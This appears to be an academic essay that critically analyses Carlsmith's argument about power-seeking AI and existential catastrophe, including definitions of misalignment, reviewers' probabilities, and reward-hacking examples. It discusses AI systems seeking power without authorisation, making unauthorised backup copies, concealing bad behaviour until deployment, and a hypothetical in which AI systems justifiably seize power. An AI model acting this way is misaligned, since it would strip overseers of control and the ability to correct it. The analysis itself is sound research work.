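> Problems with their objectives could lead capable, strategically aware planners to try to gain or keep power in unintended ways. It will be much harder to build planners that would never do this once in use than to build ones that would do it on at least one input but still look attractive enough to deploy.

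This claim isn't a logical truth, because we can easily describe worlds where it is false. Developers might find that penalising power-seeking during training removes it almost completely. Or testing might expose unsafe systems, so that nobody wants to release them. Carlsmith is unsure how often systems will hide their bad behaviour, because a system would have to care about being deployed, gain enough from deployment and escape detection by people looking for such concealment.

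The definition does affect how easy the premise is to accept. Practical PS-alignment requires a perfect record, so a single lapse is enough to make a system practically PS-misaligned. Suppose that a system has a one in a million chance of a lapse on each input, and that these chances are independent. Over a million inputs, the probability of a perfect record is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

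The system is therefore more likely than not to be practically PS-misaligned, even though it behaves well on 99.9999 percent of inputs. Over ten million inputs, its chance of behaving well every time is about 1 in 22,000.

A lapse could be as small as making one unauthorised backup copy. If lapses this small count as misalignment, it is quite plausible that flawed systems will be much easier to build than flawless ones, and that they will look attractive because they nearly always work. A reader who counts only systems that would seek power on a large scale should find this premise less likely. Both readings are possible, but a reader who uses one to estimate this premise has to use the same one to estimate the next.

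Under this definition, practical alignment depends on the inputs that a system will in fact receive, so the same system might be practically PS-aligned in a library and practically PS-misaligned in a bank. An engineer can't tell which it is by examining the system alone. Anyone who calls a system practically PS-misaligned before its release is therefore already predicting that it will seek power, and needs evidence for that prediction.

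### Power-Seeking after substitution

The Power-Seeking premise combines several claims, which one can test separately.

| Part of the premise | After substitution | Remaining claim |
|---|---|---|
| A deployed system that is practically PS-misaligned in use will seek power on some input. | A deployed system that seeks power on some input it receives in use will seek power on some input. | None |
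| People will deploy systems like this by 2070. | People will deploy, by 2070, systems that seek power on some input they receive in use. | A forecast about what companies, governments and others will do |
| The power-seeking will be high-impact. | The power-seeking will do more than a trillion dollars of damage in total. | A forecast about harm, and about how well people contain it |

The critics are therefore right about the first row, which Carlsmith also treats as a matter of definition. When he discusses deployment decisions, he assumes a system that is practically PS-misaligned, which he says means that, if deployed, it will receive bad inputs and seek power in misaligned ways.

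But Alignment Difficulty doesn't include the claim that anybody will deploy these systems, however attractive they look. Carlsmith points out that if people couldn't make aeroplanes safe, we would expect people to stay on the ground rather than keep dying in crashes. Likewise, if developers couldn't stop house-cleaning robots from killing cats, the robot industry would probably struggle. Companies also have money at stake. He cites an estimate that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes cost about $20 billion directly, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

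Carlsmith expects people to deploy such systems anyway because of how people behave. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees much cleverer than humans and keeping them in a laboratory, where they work in exchange for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, win elections and plan military campaigns. They don't care about helping humans, and would take power for themselves if that got them more food. Carlsmith thinks somebody would use them in a pandemic, or when a rival was about to win. The more people who can build such systems, the more likely one of them is to be reckless or overconfident. This is plausible, but it is a claim about politics and business that could not follow from any definition of alignment.

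The trillion-dollar threshold is also a separate claim. It applies to the total damage across all systems, so a million systems that each did a million dollars of damage would reach it. This weakens Thorstad's dilemma a little, because many systems with modest flaws could together make Power-Seeking true, even if none of them came close to catastrophic underweighting. But they would have to do a great deal of damage before people noticed and stopped them.

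Carlsmith gives the premise a 65 percent chance, given the ones before it. His reasons for doubt are that

- people may respond to earlier and smaller failures,
- the systems may have limited abilities or short time horizons, which would limit the damage, and
- companies and governments have strong incentives to avoid mistakes this large.

All of these concern deployment or damage, not whether practically PS-misaligned systems seek power. This is what one would expect if that part is true by definition. The premise's probability is also easy to underestimate because it is conditional. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reported that he had worked through the argument with his own numbers and got a 3 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He then raised this to about 4 percent because he thought he had set the probability of Power-Seeking too low.

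### Does the definition include high impact?

A loose summary could easily make the whole of Power-Seeking true by definition. If someone explains that misaligned systems are "the ones that try to take over", the listener learns nothing new from the claim that these systems will seek power on a large scale.

Carlsmith's definition doesn't require power-seeking on a large scale, since it also covers minor offences like the police robot's. In one of his examples of an easy case, a laboratory notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. The system sought power, possibly because of a problem with its objectives, but did almost no damage. In another example, a great hacker who writes badly tries to gain influence through journalism. The hacker wants power and has a dangerous skill, but isn't using that skill.

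He also says that misaligned power-seeking doesn't imply a willingness to use any particular method. Developers might remove a system's tendency to hurt people directly but not its tendency to collect money or computing power without authorisation. This system would be practically PS-misaligned but might be fairly tolerable.

Carlsmith's probability estimates fit the reading that "PS-misaligned" does not by definition imply large-scale power-seeking. In an appendix, he compresses the argument into three premises, the last of which is that deployed, practically PS-misaligned systems will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe. He gives this a probability of 20 percent, given that APS systems are feasible and that the unsafe ones are much easier to build. If the definition included large-scale power-seeking, his low estimate would be hard to explain.

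### Can anyone check a system's objectives separately?

Misaligned power-seeking has to happen *because of problems with the system's objectives*, a clause that is meant to explain the behaviour. But if the only evidence for a faulty objective is the unintended power-seeking itself, the clause explains nothing, and "misaligned power-seeking" just means power-seeking that nobody intended. Carlsmith relies on intuition here and doubts that faulty objectives will always be easy to tell from other faults.

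One of Carlsmith's examples shows how hard it can be to tell a misaligned system from a mistaken one. Developers train a system to leave mazes, and in every training maze a green arrow marks the exit. When they put it in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else, the system goes to the arrow. Carlsmith says the system has learned the objective "find the green arrow", which would make it misaligned. But a system whose objective was to leave the maze, and which falsely believed that arrows mark exits, would take the same route, and it would be mistaken rather than misaligned.

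In this case, one could find out which description is right without relying on the original behaviour.

1. Give the system clear information that arrows no longer mark exits, without retraining it.
2. Check in some other way that it has taken this in, for example by seeing whether it can predict where a given path leads.
3. Put it in a maze with the exit in plain view and an arrow at a dead end.

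If the system now leaves by the exit, the problem was probably a false belief, but if it walks past the open exit to reach the arrow, the problem is probably its objectives. Carlsmith mentions other possible methods, such as searching for inputs that bring out problematic objectives and learning to read a system's objectives from its internal states. So the clause about objectives can have factual content of its own.

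Tests like this will be much harder to run on the systems the argument is about. A strategically aware system that wanted arrows might work out what the maze test was for and leave by the exit. Reading objectives from internal states would avoid this problem, but Thorstad notes that even current systems are still hard to interpret.

Some writers avoid the issue by defining the fault in terms of behaviour. In a definition that Svarc quotes, Rohin Shah and colleagues say that in *goal misgeneralisation* a model "behaves as though it is optimizing an unintended goal", despite correct feedback during training. This definition is easier to check, since the maze system fits it whichever description of the system is right. But it describes what the system did, so it can't explain why the system did it.

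Beliefs and objectives can be hard to separate even when we know both. Take the trading system that loses money because it wrongly expects a share to rise. In a footnote, Carlsmith credits Christiano with the point that if the designers couldn't correct this belief, they would prefer the system to try to *lose* money, because it would then bet against the share and make a profit. In that sense, trying to make money is the wrong objective for a system with its beliefs. Carlsmith concludes that calling its behaviour aligned depends on a common-sense view of which combination of abilities and objectives the designers had in mind.

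The term "unintended" also leaves some cases undecided. He asks whether a robot's designers intended it to react in a certain way to an asteroid impact. There may be no answer, because the designers never thought about asteroids.

This uncertainty could affect whether Power-Seeking is true. Suppose that by 2070, unintended power-seeking by APS systems has done $1.3 trillion of damage in 2021 money, and that investigators blame false beliefs for $500 billion of it. Only $800 billion is then due to faulty objectives, and the premise fails on Carlsmith's suggested threshold. If other investigators blame faulty objectives for enough of the same damage, the premise holds, although the difference would matter little to anyone who had lived through the events.

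Carlsmith's fallback of talking only about unintended or catastrophic behaviour would make the premises easier to check. But he thinks "catastrophic" is too broad, because not every catastrophe grows the way power-seeking does, and also too narrow, because some of the power-seeking that matters might not be catastrophic by itself. The fallback also drops the clause about objectives, which helps predict when a system will resist. A system that took control of a server because of a false belief should give it back once its belief is corrected, while one that took it to pursue its own objectives has a reason to resist. Without the clause, the argument needs some other reason to expect resistance.

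### The case from proxies and generalisation

Defenders can accept Thorstad's dilemma and choose the strong sense of misalignment. Their best reply is that they predict strongly misaligned systems from what is known about training, not from a definition.

Part of their case is that developers usually can't reward exactly what they want, so they reward a proxy, something that tends to go with it. One system, trained to play a boat-racing game, was rewarded for collecting points and learned to steer in circles, picking up the same ones repeatedly. Another learned to move its hand so that it looked to a human judge as though it was grasping an object when it wasn't. Carlsmith argues that this problem gets worse as systems become more capable, because they find solutions people wouldn't think of. That is partly why people value them, but it also means people can't foresee all the ways a system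 might satisfy the proxy without doing what they wanted.

A system can also generalise badly, learning the wrong goal even from perfect feedback. Bales and colleagues describe an experiment in which a system learned to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and to pick up shields for protection. It kept collecting shields where there were no monsters. Carlsmith compares this to human evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but gave them desires for things like sex and status, so many people now use birth control. A system with a hidden bad goal might also behave well until its release.

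This is evidence that training can produce goals nobody intended, but it is much weaker evidence for misalignment in the strong sense. The boat and the shield collector are closer to the green tea than to rapid swamping. Carlsmith seems aware of the gap, because after explaining how an AI system might manipulate the people who rate it, he adds in a footnote that it is "a further question" what sorts of misaligned power-seeking this would lead to.

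Thorstad answers that the argument about proxies assumes a crude way of giving goals to machines. He discusses a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. This could happen if developers had to give the system its goal as a single bare instruction. But language models already have a lot of information about what people mean and value. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours, it refused and gave moral reasons.

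Carlsmith's report contains a reply to this type of evidence. He expects advanced systems to understand what people want, because this makes them more capable, but he worries that they may not pursue it for its own sake. Clever agents trained to get bananas in a world full of humans might learn exactly what humans mean by "aligned behaviour", and behave that way whenever it earned them bananas. GPT-4o's answer shows that the model understood why the plan was wrong, and is some evidence about what it would do, but a system that only wanted bananas could have given the same answer.

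Thorstad argues that generalisation mistakes become rarer and milder as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of situations. A simple agent that learned to open chests with keys went on to hoard keys and ignore the chests, but he says any current language model can explain why that would be a mistake. He also says no known example comes close to the degree of misgeneralisation that the argument requires.

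Svarc makes a similar complaint about the examples that Cappelen and colleagues rely on. In one, a language model is supposed to work out the value of an expression and ask for any numbers it lacks, but it asks a question even though it has them all. The researchers who collected these examples designed many of them to show the effect, and warned that they provide little information about how often it happens in practice. Svarc accepts that simple examples can illustrate a more serious problem, and that others might find more worrying cases.

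Defenders sometimes argue instead that most possible goals are bad for people, so a system is unlikely to end up with a good one. Thorstad replies with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. A person with these values swapped is possible, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the options quickly increases the number of possible criminal value systems, but doesn't make him any more likely to have one.

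The mild examples don't show that strong misalignment is unlikely, either. Simple game-playing agents have no concept of human disempowerment, so we can't learn from their failures how much weight a more capable system would give to avoiding it. Researchers can study this before any system is able to take over, by giving current models a choice between completing a task and respecting human control, and seeing how much human control the models sacrifice to complete the task.

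## Are human defeat and catastrophe built into the definitions of capability and disempowerment?

An AI system that is willing to sacrifice human control may still fail to take control. In Carlsmith's argument, the claim that AI systems succeed is in the Disempowerment premise, which is roughly the following with the definitions written out.

> If capable, strategically aware planners have tried to gain or keep power in unintended ways and done more than a trillion dollars of damage, then some of these efforts will add up until nearly all humans have permanently lost power.

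This is a forecast about who wins a struggle. Carlsmith gives it a 40 percent chance, which would make little sense if his definition of a capable system already included defeating humanity.

### What advanced capability leaves open

The definition does refer to tasks that bring power in today's world. But Carlsmith deliberately set a low threshold, and he doubts that any single threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

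Carlsmith also avoids defining capability by its effects. "Transformative AI" is a common term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Any AI that disempowered everyone would qualify, but he points out that disempowerment is "the result, not the cause," and is what he is trying to forecast.

A system can meet his definition and still lose. It only has to beat the best individuals, while thousands of people working together with good technology, including other AI systems, can do much more than any individual. The definition also refers to "today's world", and a system that could break into most of the banks of 2021 might get into none in 2060 if the banks use equally good systems for their defence. New technology may require laboratories, factories and years of experiments, which are hard to hide. Several power-seeking systems might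 also obstruct each other.

Humans could lose to many competing systems even if none of them dominated the others. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees have little say over their future even though no single person or institution rules the world.

People might also respond to early failures. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led countries like the United States to use less nuclear power, and that people have held back from human cloning. But the climate problem is still getting worse, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. He also considers a compromise in which people share power with systems they can't remove. He thinks this would be dire and might not last, but while it lasted, the Disempowerment premise would be false.

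### Stronger definitions

Other definitions come closer to implying human defeat. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every cognitive domain of interest. These domains presumably include military strategy, so a superintelligence would plan a war much better than any general. This doesn't imply that it would win, because a better planner can still lose if it has too few resources, just as the best chess program can't beat a beginner if it starts with only its king.

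Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would kill everyone. They define it as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering, where steering means choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome. This is closer to the idea of getting one's way, but the definition still compares the mind with individual humans and doesn't specify its resources. It also excludes problems that leave little room to improve on human performance, such as noughts and crosses. There may be plenty of room to improve on human performance at taking the world from billions of people who control the power stations, but that is a factual claim. Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately that humans would lose, partly through a fictional scenario about an AI system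 that escapes its developers' control.

The argument in *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) has only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper defines "extremely powerful" as having the kind of capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival. The second premise is therefore that systems with these capabilities will destroy humanity. This is not true by definition, because being able to destroy something doesn't entail destroying it. For example, a country with a large nuclear arsenal can threaten millions of people for decades without killing them.

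Cappelen and colleagues describe two ways in which this premise could fail. The systems' goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Dung argues in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that this list may be incomplete, because there could be many superhuman systems at once. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they are happy to add the case in which well-behaved systems restrain the others. Svarc objects that nation-states often conflict without destroying one another. The three reply that states deter each other because they are roughly comparable in power, and that it isn't clear people could deter vastly more powerful AI systems. These arguments are all about facts, as we would expect if the premise isn't true by definition.

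Their definition does make the *first* premise hard to check. They count relatively weak AI systems that cause human extinction over hundreds of years as powerful enough, because the systems caused extinction in the end. Someone who examined the same systems in their first decade might have called them harmless. On this usage, any AI systems that destroy humanity were by definition extremely powerful, but people may not find this out until it is too late.

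A writer could go further and call a system "capable of defeating humanity" only if it would succeed whenever it tried. It would then be true by definition that humanity loses if such a system tries.

| What the system must be like | Is "it would defeat us if it tried" a factual claim? | What becomes harder to support |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power (Carlsmith) | Yes, and it may well be false. | Least of all, since this is the lowest bar. |
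| Far better than humans in nearly every cognitive domain (Bostrom) | Yes, though it is much more plausible. | That people can build something this good at nearly everything |
| Far better than any human at nearly all prediction and steering (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Yes, but less so if taking over the world counts as one of the steering problems. | That its skill extends to steering a world full of people who resist |
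| Able to threaten humanity's survival (Cappelen and colleagues) | Yes. A threat can fail. | That AI will reach this level, which depends partly on human defences |
| Certain to succeed if it tries | No | That people can build something that would beat every defence they will have |

Carlsmith's 65 percent for Possibility applies only to systems like those in the top row, so we can't combine it with the guaranteed victory in the bottom row. Defeat is easier to infer for systems further down the table, but it is harder to show that anyone can build them. Cappelen and colleagues make this easier to show by allowing a few thousand years for building such a system, while Carlsmith's argument stops at 2070.

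### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse the classic argument of equivocation. They reconstruct it as follows.

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (Bostrom calls this the *orthogonality thesis*.)
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

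They think premise 1 is about *general* intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and premise 2 is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. Each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence", but the conclusion follows only if both use the same sense.

Suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than any human, but it threatens nobody because it considers only the board. To become dangerous, a game-playing system would have to notice that it could also win by securing its electricity supply or killing its opponent. Müller and Cannon argue that a system able to consider such options should also be able to ask whether winning is worth it. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and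 may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

If both premises are about general intelligence, premise 2 looks doubtful. Humans can reflect on their goals and change them for ethical reasons, so a system that greatly exceeds humans could presumably do so too.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A system whose goal is to maximize paperclips can consider whether it should protect ecosystems instead, but it has to judge the question by some standard, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Switching goals would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. Häggström leaves open whether moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants, would change this.

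This answers the charge that the argument is invalid, because a system could notice that electricity is useful without being willing to give up its goal. But part of Häggström's defence is true by definition. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the system couldn't realise that ecosystems matter more and change its mind. Häggström answered that such a system would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips, only of making them until it found something worthier. On this usage, no paperclip maximiser could be argued out of its goal on ethical grounds, whatever anyone observed. The factual question is then whether training will produce systems with such rigid goals or systems open to persuasion, as many humans are.

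The orthogonality thesis can't settle this, because it is only the claim that any combination of intelligence and goals is possible. Carlsmith, who credits the point to Chalmers, notes that some combinations could still be much more common than others in practice.

The claim in premise 1 that superintelligence "would be out of human control" needs as much support as the rest of the premise. Müller and Cannon's explanation is that entities more intelligent than humans are hard to control. But "hard" doesn't mean "impossible", and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't mention control. Because premise 1 combines the two claims, a reader who thinks superintelligence is coming could easily accept human defeat along with it. Carlsmith separates the two claims and says that very little in his report depends on the term "intelligence".

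Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object more directly to inferring power from intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Humans owe much of their power to technology, not just to their brains. People could therefore let AI systems become more capable while limiting their power, for example by restricting what they can access.

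Some of Carlsmith's own examples support this separation. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. A human without education or help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

But separating intelligence from power doesn't remove the danger. Cappelen and colleagues imagine millions of AI systems, no more intelligent than humans, that control much of the economy and many weapons. These systems would be powerful because people had put them in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that putting them in charge is a choice, but competing companies and armies may find it hard not to do so, however we define intelligence.

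### What humanity's potential is

The Catastrophe premise is that if AI systems win, the result would be an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord defines this as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith defines it as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that human civilisation could realistically have.

If humanity's potential means the ability of humans to decide their own future, the premise is nearly true by definition, because people who have permanently lost power can't decide their future. But if it means the value of what could happen, the premise means that the future under AI control would be worth much less than the futures people could otherwise have had. Defending that requires a forecast of what the AI systems would do and a moral judgement about what makes a future good. Two people could agree on everything that would happen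 under AI rule and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe.

The word "humanity" can also change meaning. In the Disempowerment premise, it means human beings, but Ord says that in his definition it should include any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. If the AI systems were moral agents, a future that went well for them could fulfil some of humanity's potential in Ord's sense, even if humans had no power in it.

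Ord deliberately leaves open how to measure potential, and Carlsmith explains in a footnote why measuring it is difficult. Suppose two futures are equally likely before a takeover, one worth 100 and the other worth 20. After the takeover, the AI systems could still hand power back and bring about the future worth 100, but there is only a 1 percent chance that they will. Otherwise the future is worth nothing.

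- If potential is the value of the *best* future still open, it is 100 before the takeover and 100 after it, so the takeover isn't a catastrophe.
- If potential is the *expected* value of the future, it falls from 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 to 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the takeover is a catastrophe.

Expected value gives the more sensible answer here, but it also means that some bad news counts as a catastrophe. If astronomers learned that the universe was much smaller than they had thought, the expected value of the future might fall just as far, even though nothing had happened to anyone.

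Carlsmith puts the probability of the Catastrophe premise at 95 percent if the other premises are true, and says he hasn't thought about it very much. He doubts that AI systems will adopt good objectives just because those objectives are right. A system built to lose at chess wouldn't start trying to win as it became more intelligent. But he allows that the systems might be conscious and enjoy their lives, or might share some human values.

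Müller and Cannon go further and say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best. If it were, they add, people should probably not call it a "risk". On that usage, an existential risk is by definition a risk of something bad, but someone still has to show that a particular outcome is bad.

### Kinds of disempowerment

The moral judgement also depends on what people lose. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment.

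- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation:** people lose the ability to build good lives, for example by getting food and shelter or forming relationships.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humans lose their influence over how civilisation develops.

Power over other people doesn't always disempower them. Bales gives the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, but does so with the players' consent and for their benefit. Domination sounds bad because "illegitimate" is part of its definition. Anyone who says AI systems would dominate people therefore has to show that the systems' power would be illegitimate, which is partly a moral question.

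Bales argues that human disempowerment doesn't follow merely from AI systems gaining power, and that its most radical forms would require AI systems to gain an extreme amount of power. He mostly sets aside how bad each form would be.

People could suffer one kind of disempowerment without another. If AI systems permanently ran the world's governments, and ran them well, while humans lived long, comfortable lives and made their own private choices, people would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise could plausibly cover this future, so defending his Catastrophe premise would require showing that it is a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues call it a "loss of control" and don't count it as an existential catastrophe. They use that term only if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices and control their own destiny, or if nearly all of them die.

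Their definition also leaves out a future where people survive for thousands of years at a very low level of welfare. When the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raised this possibility, they agreed that it was excluded and said that different definitions are useful for different purposes. That is reasonable, but many people would find this miserable future much worse than comfortable lives under AI governments. Readers can't learn much from a probability of "existential catastrophe" unless they know which of these futures it includes.

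### When people should have given up power

Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI systems may ultimately be right, and that sufficiently sophisticated systems may have just claims to political rights. If so, people could lose power that they ought to have given up.

Suppose many AI systems are conscious and can suffer, and people force them to work in terrible conditions. The systems ask for rights, people refuse, and the systems take over, at great economic cost but with little violence. They end the forced labour and leave humans comfortable but permanently without political power. Carlsmith's first five premises could all be true in this story, because whether power-seeking is "misaligned" depends on what the designers intended, not on whether they were right to intend it. But someone who gives the welfare of AI systems as much weight as human welfare might think that the takeover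 made the future better, and that permanent human control would have been a catastrophe.

A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a LessWrong article, writes that human disempowerment is fine if a better and smarter system replaces humans. Bales mentions a less controversial case, in which a cruel dictator loses control of society to AI systems. If the dictatorship would otherwise have been permanent, most people would have had little influence to lose, and rule by AI might be no worse for them.

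Carlsmith replies that he is concerned with *unintentional* disempowerment. He doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to power over AI systems. He wants people to avoid losing control before they understand what is at stake and can choose wisely whether to share power. This is a good reason to fear a takeover, because people who have permanently lost power can't correct the mistake if the new rulers are cruel or indifferent. The systems that seize power also may not be the ones with a just claim to it. These are reasons to expect a takeover to go badly, but they don't rule out one that isn't a catastrophe.

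## Does a definitional step move the empirical burden or hide it?

A stronger definition of "misaligned" makes it harder to show that people will deploy misaligned systems and easier to show that these systems will seek power. The two changes cancel exactly if the writer keeps to one definition. A problem arises when someone combines the probability of one premise under a weak definition with the probability of the next under a strong one.

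### The same futures, counted in two ways

Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures. In 900 of them, people deploy AI systems with at least a slight flaw in their goals, like the menu planner's excessive interest in green tea. In 90 of those 900, the flawed systems go on to seek power with high impact. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

On a weak definition, any system with a flawed goal is misaligned. The probability that people deploy misaligned systems is then 0.9 (900 in 1,000), and the probability that these systems seek power with high impact is 0.1 (90 in 900).

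On a strong definition, a system is misaligned only if it has a flawed goal and will seek power with high impact. The probability that people deploy such systems is 0.09. If they do, the probability of power-seeking is 1 by definition.

| Definition of "misaligned" | People deploy misaligned systems | These systems seek power with high impact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak in both steps | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
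| Strong in both steps | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Weak, then strong | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Strong, then weak | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.009 |

Using either definition throughout gives 0.09, because 90 of the 1,000 futures contain high-impact power-seeking whatever people call the systems. Multiplying 0.9 from the weak definition by 1 from the strong one gives 0.9, ten times too high. The opposite mixture gives an answer ten times too low.

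The same holds for any numbers. Let F be the final event, and let M be the event that people deploy misaligned systems, in whichever sense. If F can't happen without M, then

P(F) = P(M) × P(F, given M)

The left side doesn't depend on what "misaligned" means, so a definition that makes M ten times less likely has to make F ten times more likely given M.

Some strong definitions break the condition that F can't happen without M. Suppose that "misaligned" covered only rapid swamping, in which a system values some goal enough to outweigh the harm of disempowering people. Suppose also that in 30 of the 90 futures, the damage came from many systems with milder flaws. The product would then fall to 0.06 without the world being any safer, because the argument would leave out a third of the danger.

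The definition of the final event also has to stay the same. If one reader counts comfortable lives under AI governments as a catastrophe and another doesn't, their totals can differ even if they agree about what will happen.

A strong definition moves the whole empirical burden to the first premise without reducing it. To support a probability of 0.09 for that premise, a writer has to show that people will deploy flawed systems and that some of these will seek power on a large scale. The two steps under a weak definition required the same evidence.

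### Moving the burden in the open

Nate Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* contains a good example of moving the empirical burden openly. Soares replaces "APS systems" with his own concept, "Scary" systems, which can think deeply enough to do things like design lethal nanomachines. He then works through a three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix.

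| Premise in the short version | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build such systems by 2070. | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy. | 35% | 95% |
| The unsafe ones will disempower humans on a catastrophic scale. | 20% | 95% |
| Product | About 5% | About 77% |

The two columns concern slightly different systems. Soares says this difference may have moved some of the disagreement from the third premise to the second, because the systems people deploy would come from a scarier class. His 85 percent is also a bolder claim than it looks. Carlsmith replies that he would be open to betting against Soares if Soares means a single system that could easily kill everyone with nanotechnology.

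Soares also says that a Scary system is more like an alien mind than an extension of a human's will. Carlsmith doesn't want this in the definition, because he wants it to be "an open question" whether such systems will be aligned once people can build them.

Garfinkel's review for Open Philanthropy proposed a different change, which was to define an APS system as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it great and lasting power over its users. This is neater than Carlsmith's three-part definition, but a system would then qualify only if it could probably get past the defences around it. Carlsmith prefers to measure capability against today's world, which leaves open the possibility that the systems wouldn't get much power.

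### How people lose track of it

People are more likely to make this mistake by citing evidence for a weak claim as support for a strong one, since few would multiply 0.9 by 1 after seeing both definitions side by side.

Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering them. Another system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top. It learned to stand the red brick on its end and let it fall over. These cases show that training can produce systems that do the wrong thing, but neither system did anything like disempowering people.

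Such cases are still some evidence for the strong claim, and a calculation shows how much. Suppose that a reader starts with a probability of 0.6 that people will deploy systems with flawed goals, and 0.06 that they will deploy systems whose flawed goals lead to high-impact power-seeking. Suppose also that researchers would find cases like the tomatoes with probability 0.9 if people are going to deploy flawed systems, and 0.15 if they aren't. Finally, suppose that the cases are equally likely whether or not the flawed systems would go on to seek power. By Bayes' theorem, after learning of the tomatoes the reader should believe

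- the weak claim with probability (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15) = 0.9, and
- the strong claim with probability (0.06 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15) = 0.09.

Both claims became one and a half times as likely, but the strong one is still improbable. A writer who calls both of them "misalignment" can easily present the weaker claim's probability of 0.9 as support for the strong one. To bring the two probabilities closer together, researchers would need to find evidence that is more likely if flawed systems will seek power than if they won't.

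A definitional step can also lead people to examine the wrong premise. Critics tend to attack "misaligned systems will seek power over humans" because it sounds dramatic, but a writer using the strong definition can correctly reply that this follows from what "misaligned" means. The premise that now needs evidence is "people will deploy misaligned systems," which goes unchallenged because it sounds like a remark about ordinary software faults.

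In Carlsmith's argument, a definition could most easily hide the empirical burden in the Possibility premise. Carlsmith says his 65 percent for this premise comes mainly from his own forecast of AI progress, which his report doesn't discuss. Anyone who adopted Garfinkel's definition and kept the 65 percent would be claiming that AI systems will probably be able to gain lasting power over their users, and nothing in the report would support that. Readers would probably still look for the controversial claim under Disempowerment.

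### What reviewers thought of each premise

Open Philanthropy asked several people to review Carlsmith's draft and give their own probabilities. The reviewers included the philosophers Levinstein, Tarsney, Thorstad and David Wallace, the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, and the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put nearly the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Their final median estimates are from May 2023.

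The table gives these probabilities in percent. Each is conditional on the premises before it, except in the last column, which gives each person's overall estimate. Soares chose his six numbers quickly while making a point about method.

| | Possibility | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | Power-Seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
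| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
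| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | over 77 |

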